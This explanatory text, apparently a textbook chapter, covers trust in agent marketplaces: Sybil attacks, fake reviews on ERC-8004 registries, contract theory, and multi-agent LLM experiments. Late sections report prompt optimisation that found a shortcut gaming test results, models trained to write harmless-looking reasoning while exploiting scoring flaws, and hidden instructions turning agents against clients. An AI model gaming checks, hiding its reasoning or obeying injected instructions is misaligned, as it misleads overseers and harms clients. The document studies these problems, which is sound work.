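EigenTrust gives newcomers a reputation of zero, the same as the worst offenders, so an offender gains nothing by rejoining under a new name. The drawback is that honest newcomers are rated no better than the worst offenders.

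### Many names at once

An agent can also mount a Sybil attack, running many identities at once and having them praise one another. In 2002, John Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that no useful reputation formula can resist fake identities if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats all agents alike. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake identities, with one of them in the position of the best-rated agent. Because the two patterns of ratings are identical, the formula must give both agents the same score.

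A formula can resist the attack if it starts from particular agents that the user already trusts. For example, it can treat each rating as a limit on how much trust can pass from one agent to another, then calculate how much can flow from the buyer to the provider. If honest agents have placed trust worth 3 in the provider and all its fake names together, none of those names can score more than 3, however highly they rate one another. But a buyer with no chain of ratings leading to a provider learns nothing about it, even if the provider has served other buyers well for years. Different buyers will also get different scores for the same provider.

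### What a good name is worth on eBay

In a controlled experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues measured the value of a reputation among people. An established eBay seller of vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names created for the experiment. Since the same person described, packed and sent the cards, any consistent difference in price had to come from the names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name.

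On a fee of 25, such a premium would be about 2 per deal. A provider that dropped its name would have to forgo the premium on about 19 deals to lose 37.5. The comparison is rough because a new seller may also make fewer sales.

A smaller experiment compared new seller names with and without bad reviews. One or two negative reviews made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. This is some evidence against the idea that reputation disciplines newcomers, although buyers may already have distrusted all the new names so much that a complaint made little difference. The results come from one seller and one type of goods, and buyer agents that can read every review may react differently.

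### A public registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is the largest test so far of open reputation among software agents. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The standard adds three registries to protocols such as A2A. One gives each agent an identity, one collects clients' reviews, and one is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

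For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
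| Reviewers flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those of flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They flagged reviewers whose accounts could be traced to the same original source of money. This doesn't prove that the accounts had one owner, since a platform can fund many unrelated users, so the true share of fakes may be lower. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

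The reviews have other weaknesses, however one identifies fakes. On each chain, 98.7% to 100% of reviews contained no evidence of a payment or a task. The software stops an agent's registered owner from reviewing it, but the owner can use a new account. Reviewers also used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars. A plain average of these numbers means little, and a single extreme value can shift it by any amount. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

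Ethereum's *ERC-8004* had acknowledged that fake identities could inflate reputations, but left it to other services to rate reviewers and filter their reviews. One version required scores to be between 0 and 100 and clients to get an agent's signed authorisation before reviewing it. The registries that Xiong and colleagues studied had neither rule. Requiring authorisation would have blocked reviews from strangers, but would also have let agents choose their own reviewers.

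Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring proof of payment, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded by the same source. They have not tested these changes. Proof of payment may help less than it seems to, because a provider can pay itself from another account and lose only the transaction fees. Medians are also easy to shift when each agent has few reviews.

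It is unclear how much harm the fake reviews have done. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a score. The median agent on Base whose income they could trace had received $0.70. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) also found that a few accounts produced much of the feedback and that little real reputation had formed. Both studies cover the standard's early months, when many owners may have registered agents just to reserve a name.

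An owner can also sell an agent's identity in the registry, and the reviews stay with it even if the buyer runs a different system behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should instead link the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. A client could then see whether the system doing the work is the one that earned the reviews.

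### Gossip among language models

Agents that run on language models can also share opinions in plain words. In RepuNet, described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent judges after an interaction whether it is satisfied with its partner, then decides whether to gossip and, if so, to which of the agents it knows. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticizes RepuNet for relying on some altruistic agents added from the start, and studies agents that are all self-interested. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation among such agents when each reads the others' messages before deciding how to act.

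This line of research uses donation games, in which an agent gives up a small payoff so that another agent gets a larger one. The receiver knows whether it got the benefit, so the games lack the main difficulty in the running example, where an honest provider can fail through bad luck. Gossip can convey details that a numerical score leaves out, such as why a report was late, but it can also mislead agents that accept unverified claims.

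### What else a buyer can rely on

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare reputation with five other grounds for trusting an agent:

| Ground for trust | What the buyer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description, such as an A2A card | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief | A signed credential from a third party | It may be out of date, or the issuer careless |
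| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a computation ran as stated | It is expensive, and many tasks can't be specified precisely enough |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Reviews and past results | Fake reviewers, and no record for newcomers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limits may also prevent useful work |

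Hu and Rong conclude that none of these is enough alone. They recommend proof and stakes for actions that could do serious harm, with credentials for finding partners and reputation as an additional signal. They analyze designs and do not measure how well any combination works. ERC-8004's third registry was supposed to support stronger checks such as proof and stakes, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of it on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

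Hu and Rong also point out a weakness of reputation that is particular to language models. Instructions hidden in a document can make an agent with an excellent record act against its client in the middle of a job. Even honest reviews of its past work may not reveal this risk.

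## Results or process: when judging by results is enough

A buyer seldom learns how a provider's agent works, so contracts and trust evaluations mostly rely on results, such as whether a report was correct and on time. Norms and protocols mostly govern visible conduct, such as who may send which message or pass data to whom. There are good reasons to leave the hidden process alone, but buyers are worse off for not seeing it, and some kinds of work are hard to judge by their results.

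### The case for results

A third party can check a result. If the buyer and the provider disagree about whether a report names the right supplier, an arbiter can look up the supplier without access to either agent's program. The arbiter has no such test for whether the provider tried hard enough. Singh made the same point about messages when he argued that a test of compliance has to rest on public facts.

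Judging by results also leaves the provider free to choose its method. A contract that demanded 20 searches per report would penalise a provider that found the answer in one good database. If a better model appears, a provider paid for correct reports can adopt it without renegotiating the contract.

The buyer usually wants the result, and cares about effort mainly because it makes a correct report more likely. But a provider could break into a competitor's database to write a correct report, or sell the buyer's question afterwards. Neither would show in the report, so the buyer needs rules about conduct to deal with such cases.

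### What seeing effort is worth

In the running example, a buyer with a perfect check pays 33.75 on average for careful work and gains 56.25. If the buyer could see effort, it could pay 20 for careful work and nothing for cheap work, and gain 70. It should therefore pay at most the difference, 13.75, to see effort.

| Check on the report | Buyer's best gain without seeing effort | Gain if it sees effort | Worth of seeing effort |
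|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 56.25 | 70 | 13.75 |
| Passes 20% of wrong reports | 46.25 | 70 | 23.75 |
| Passes 30% of wrong reports | 45 (cheap work) | 70 | 25 |

With either of the first two checks, the provider already works carefully, so seeing its effort only moves money from the provider to the buyer. If seeing effort cost 10, a buyer with a perfect check would still gain 3.75, but the two sides together would lose 10, and the provider would have good reason to refuse. With the worst check, seeing effort replaces cheap work with careful work and raises the surplus by 25. The buyer could then offer the provider part of that gain in return for opening its logs.

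A principal that runs its own agent can also control some of the inputs to its work. Su treats the model, its thinking time and its tools as things a contract can set, while effort stays hidden. In an experiment with two models and 60 tasks, a policy that allocated more of these resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A buyer from another firm would find this harder, because it would need proof of which model the provider had used.

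### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that when a contract pays by result, extra information about the agent's effort can make both sides better off. The information can be imperfect, but it has to reveal something about effort that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Suppose the buyer can check perfectly whether a report is correct and can add one of two signals. The first is an access log that shows whether the provider opened every source it cites. Careful work produces a complete log 80% of the time and low-effort work 60% of the time, whether or not the report is correct. The second is a reader's approval. Readers approve of 90% of correct reports and 30% of wrong ones, however the provider worked. The buyer now pays only if the report is correct and the added signal is good.

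| Added signal | Good after careful work | Good after cheap work | Payment | Average payment | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37.50 | 33.75 | – |
| Complete access log | 80% | 60% | 35.71 | 25.71 | 8.04 |
| Reader's approval | 84% | 60% | 41.67 | 33.75 | 0 |

Readers' approval does not help the buyer here, although it differs more between careful and low-effort work than the log does. Approval depends on effort only through correctness, which the buyer already knows. With the check that passes 20% of wrong reports, the buyer is less sure of correctness, so approval becomes useful. If readers and the check make their mistakes independently, adding approval cuts the average payment from 43.75 to 36.58.

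The log is useful only if providers have no cheap way to fake it. Suppose a provider can open every source without reading any of them, at a cost of 1. Under the contract with the log, a provider that does this alongside cheap work earns 11.86 on average. Careful work earns at most 11.14, even if the provider also makes sure the log is complete. The provider therefore chooses cheap work, and the buyer gains only 32.14, less than if it had ignored the log and paid a flat 5 for cheap work.

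Holmstrom also worked out that, under the best contract, bonuses and penalties are larger when the result is stronger evidence about effort. He added that a penalty is not quite a punishment for detected shirking, because a principal that has designed the contract well already knows what a rational agent will do. A buyer that pays 37.50 for correct reports can expect careful work, but it still has to withhold payment for a wrong report because the provider would work less carefully without that threat.

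Holmstrom's model differs from the running example because the agent dislikes risk. The principal has to compensate the agent for an uncertain income, and better information reduces this cost. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. With his numbers, the best contract based on running time alone leads to half the effort the two sides would choose if the owner could observe the repairman's effort.

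The general proof relies on a shortcut called the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain from a small change in effort. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2018) notes that Holmstrom's condition assumes this shortcut is valid. The calculations for the running example don't need the shortcut, because they directly compare two ways of working.

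### When results are enough

Harris and Raviv (1979) identified two cases in which monitoring an agent's action brings no gain. In the first, the agent is risk neutral. The provider in the running example is risk neutral, but seeing its effort is still worth 13.75 because limited liability rules out a penalty for wrong reports.

In the second case, everyone knows afterwards how the action led to the payoff. For example, if the buyer later learns how hard its question was and can figure out what careful work would have produced, it can tell whether a wrong report came from carelessness on an easy question or bad luck on an impossible one.

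Sometimes checking a single feature of the result is enough. In an example from Holmstrom, some poor outcomes can't occur if the agent makes the agreed effort, so an agent that makes it never faces the severe penalty for those outcomes. Suppose careful work never produces an invented source, while 20% of cheap reports contain one. The buyer could pay a flat fee of 20 and take a deposit of 75, which the provider loses if a source turns out to be invented. Cheap work then saves the provider 15 but costs it an average of 15 in lost deposits. A careful provider always gets its deposit back, and the buyer gains the full 70.

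### Work that nobody measures

In many jobs, the buyer can check only part of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents said that teachers would teach what the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In a 1989 case, a South Carolina teacher gave ninth-grade students answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. Factories that pay per item can have the same problem, because workers may produce more at the expense of quality or neglect the machines.

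Suppose a provider has already paid for ten hours of computing, so using them to produce a report costs it nothing more. The part of the report that is hard to measure might be a section on what the provider could not find out. The buyer can check the report's facts but can't grade that section.

| Hours on facts | Hours on gaps | Value of facts | Value of section on gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
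| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Under a flat fee, the provider has no reason to prefer either division and may as well follow the buyer's instructions, which gives a total of 85. If the buyer adds even a small bonus for correct facts, the provider spends all ten hours on facts and the total falls to 60.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be best even when part of the work can be measured well and objectively. More generally, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that compete with it for the agent's attention. The flat fee works in this example only because the hours cost the provider nothing extra. If the provider had to pay for each hour, it would do as little as possible under a flat fee, as in the running example.

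One remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and tie only the first worker's pay strongly to results. The buyer could hire one provider to establish the facts and pay a second a flat fee to look for gaps. This is easier with software agents than with employees because starting a second agent costs little, but the second provider still needs some reason to do the job well.

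An employer can also restrict an agent's outside work. In their theory, these restrictions should be strictest where performance is hard to measure, because the employer can't use pay to direct the agent's attention. They mention studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff when some aspects of performance were hard to measure. This fits the theory, although such comparisons can't rule out other reasons. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom described his work as moving from pay for performance towards multitasking and the nonfinancial instruments that firms use.

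### Rare, late and unpayable losses

Results are also poor evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a provider can save 1 per job by not scanning its files for malicious code. Without the scan, the buyer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000, an average loss of 10. A provider that never scans has a 90% chance of completing 100 jobs without an accident. Its Beta estimate would then be 99%, the same as for a provider that always scans.

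If the marketplace penalized only accidents, the penalty would have to be 1,000 (1 / 0.001) to deter the provider from skipping the scan. If the provider has deposited only 50, skipping the scan saves it 1 and has an expected loss of 0.05. The marketplace could instead inspect one job in 20 and fine the provider 20 if it skipped the scan. This is enough to deter the provider, and the deposit covers the fine. Even if each inspection cost 20, the average cost would be only 1 per job. But inspection works only if the provider's conduct leaves a trace that is hard to fake.

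An insurer could cover the loss of 10,000, but the provider would then have even less reason to scan. Holmstrom showed that accident insurance should include a deductible, the part of the loss that the insured party bears, if their care makes accidents less likely. Here the deductible would have to be 1,000 to make scanning worthwhile, and the provider can't pay that either. The insurer would therefore have to inspect the provider's conduct or make scanning a condition of cover.

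Other results arrive too late. Suppose the buyer needs six months to find out whether a report was correct, and an independent party holds the payment until then. If the provider values money in six months at 80% of money today, the buyer has to promise 46.88 for a correct report instead of 37.50, which reduces the buyer's gain from 56.25 to 47.81. If the provider values it at less than 75%, the buyer would do better to buy cheap work. If the provider has already been paid, it may have left by the time the error appears.

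Delayed results also weaken trust evaluations. A provider that switches to a worse model and completes one report a week can deliver 26 reports before the result of the first one reaches its record. Evidence about conduct, such as a missing access log, is available on the day of delivery.

### Competence and willingness

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone objected to treating trust as a mere quantity. As Ramchurn and colleagues describe their theory, an agent that wants to delegate a task should form several beliefs about the other agent:

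- it is able to do the task (competence);
- it has decided to do it (willingness);
- it is stable enough to keep to that decision (persistence);
- its motives for helping will probably outweigh any motives against (motivation).

A success rate combines failures that have different causes. Suppose two providers each get half their reports right, one because it has no access to a paid database and the other because it saves money by using less computing. Paying for correct reports may lead the second provider to use more computing, but it can't give the first one access to the database. A buyer that knows only the 50% rate, and not the cause of the failures, may therefore offer the wrong contract.

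A buyer can't easily tell whether a provider is able and willing to do a job, because a provider that wants the job will claim to be both, whether or not it is, and the buyer can't observe its motives. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that models based on results could supply the evidence for the buyer's beliefs about ability and willingness. They also note that the theory is inspired by people, who aren't always rational, and that reasoning about so many factors can require a lot of computation.

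The two approaches are compatible if the buyer varies the conditions. The buyer could give the first provider access to the database, or offer the second a bonus for correct reports, and see whether results improve. The buyer would then be using results and visible conduct as evidence about motives.

### A game about paying to help

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Dane Malenfant, uses a similar method to test whether language models will give something up when doing so mainly benefits another agent. Two agents each have a case with several options. Each option has a visible value, but one option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

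Each agent first chooses between answering a question of its own, which earns 0.35, and querying its partner's case, which costs 0.10. An agent that queries can then post an anonymous warning about the unsafe option. Finally, both agents choose an option in their own case. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing the most valuable safe option, and each earns a further 0.50 if both do so. If agents pass on and use warnings correctly, and have no other way to identify the unsafe option, the first agent's payoffs are as follows:

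| First agent's choice | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query. But querying is no better than answering unless the partner is more than 90% likely to query, so a cautious agent will keep its own reward.

Malenfant ran 45 games with each of five large models at these payoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol agents queried every time, and the team always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 agents queried 90% of the time, and the team succeeded in 77.8% of games. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 22.2% of games and Nemotron-3 Ultra in 20.0%. Fable 5 queried 26.7% of the time and never succeeded. Thirteen smaller open models also mostly failed. Some rarely queried, while others queried often but did not pass on or use what they learned.

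Larger groups succeeded less often because every agent had to choose correctly. With ten GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 96% of individual choices were correct but only 68.9% of groups succeeded, about the rate expected if the ten choices were independent (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%). Groups of Opus agents stopped succeeding altogether at six members, mainly because the agents queried less often. Group results alone would not show that these declines had different causes.

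### Models that helped at their own cost

In a second experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that only the incentive varied. The partner always queried, and the team succeeded whenever the tested agent queried too. The team reward was 1 in total, and the tested agent received a share α of it. With a query cost of *k*, querying earned the agent more than answering its own question if

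α > 0.35 + *k*

For example, at a cost of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should query if its share is above 45%. Each model made 3,015 decisions across different costs and shares.

| Model | Queried when querying lost it money | Queried when both choices paid the same | Queried when querying paid more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
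| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron followed their private incentive almost exactly. Opus did so near the threshold, querying in only 14.8% of decisions where this meant a loss of 0.05, but it helped more often when the loss was larger. Muse and Fable usually helped even when this lowered their own payoff. All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so Muse and Fable had not misunderstood them. In short explanations requested by the prompt, Fable typically acknowledged the loss and gave its partner's safety as the reason for accepting it.

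These differences support Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between competence and willingness, because models with the same understanding made different choices. But the finding came from watching what the models did as the payoffs changed, not from examining their motives directly.

Fable also was not helpful in every setting. In the full game, where it had to rely on a partner, it mostly kept its own reward. It queried 55.6% of the time when querying was free, but only 5.6% of the time when a query cost 0.15. The payoffs were numbers in a prompt, and Fable dismissed the private gain as synthetic in some of its explanations. A company that pays for its agent's computing may train or instruct the agent to take costs more seriously.

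### A shortcut that produced perfect results

Malenfant then used GEPA, an automatic method, to improve the models' prompts. The model reviews its past games and scores and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps those that score better. With Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The agents had stopped helping each other because they no longer needed to. In these games, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. No prompt had stated this, but under the optimised instructions the agents treated the top option as unsafe and chose the next one. Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed that pattern.

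| Which option was unsafe | Success with Muse's optimised prompts | Success with its original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most valuable | 100% | 22.2% |
| No link to value | 12.5% | 89.1% |
| Always the least valuable | 0% | 100% |

The failures in the last row weren't dangerous, because the agents rejected the most valuable option, which was now safe, and took the second best. In other tasks, a shortcut that fails could cause harm.

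The comparison is even clearer with Opus, where three optimised prompts all reached 100% success in the original games. One prompt had the agents query every time, and success stayed at 100% after both changes. With the other two, the agents almost never queried, and success fell to 12.5% and then to 0%. A buyer that looked only at the original results would have rated the three prompts equally.

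To prevent such shortcuts, Malenfant developed a training method called CREDIT. It creates sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It rewards a query only if the outcome is better than it would have been without one, after allowing for the query's cost. With the resulting prompts, Muse and Opus agents always queried and succeeded under all three patterns. Smaller models improved but still failed in most of the original games. OLMo-7B's success rate rose from 1% to 42% and Gemma 4B's from 0% to 26%.

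Rewarding the process also has a drawback, because it can encourage unnecessary steps. When the least valuable option was unsafe, Opus agents with CREDIT prompts still paid for a query every time, although they would have done just as well without one. A buyer that insists on a particular method may likewise pay for steps that are no longer useful.

Malenfant exposed the shortcut by changing the games and checking the results again, so results can reveal a bad process if the tests are varied enough. A marketplace could do the same by mixing in questions that break the usual patterns. It would need some idea of which patterns a provider might rely on, and a record of whether agents queried would help it decide where to look.

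### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text might show the buyer some of the hidden process, but the provider or the model's developer may not share it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic lets callers receive the raw text, a summary or neither, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries.

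The text may also leave out what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer didn't mention it. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Access to the reasoning therefore revealed many influences that the answers left out, but not all of them.

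*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's reasoning reflects its actual computation from whether a monitor can use that reasoning to detect a particular kind of behaviour. A buyer may be able to read the reasoning without knowing either. In one of the paper's experiments, a monitor correctly recognised when a hint had changed an answer, although seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model that explained the change. In another, on security flaws, researchers found relevant signals inside the models, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

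*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that even reasoning the model needs to reach its answer can contain a wrong derivation. It also summarises other recent work that found most current frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Models have more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is too hard to solve without writing it out. But when developers penalised bad reasoning during training, models learned to write harmless-looking text while still exploiting flaws in the scoring. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the same problem, along with evidence that marking individual steps trains models better than marking only final answers.

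A buyer should therefore be wary of paying for reasoning that looks careful, for the same reason it should be wary of paying for a complete access log. The reasoning is more useful for deciding which reports to check. Suppose half of all reports come from careful work and half from low-effort work, and a monitor flags the reasoning behind 10% of the careful reports and 60% of the low-effort ones. If flags are unrelated to correctness within each group, the buyer can find 52% of the wrong reports by checking only the 35% that are flagged. Providers would then have a reason to write reasoning that avoids flags, so the buyer should also check some unflagged reports at random.
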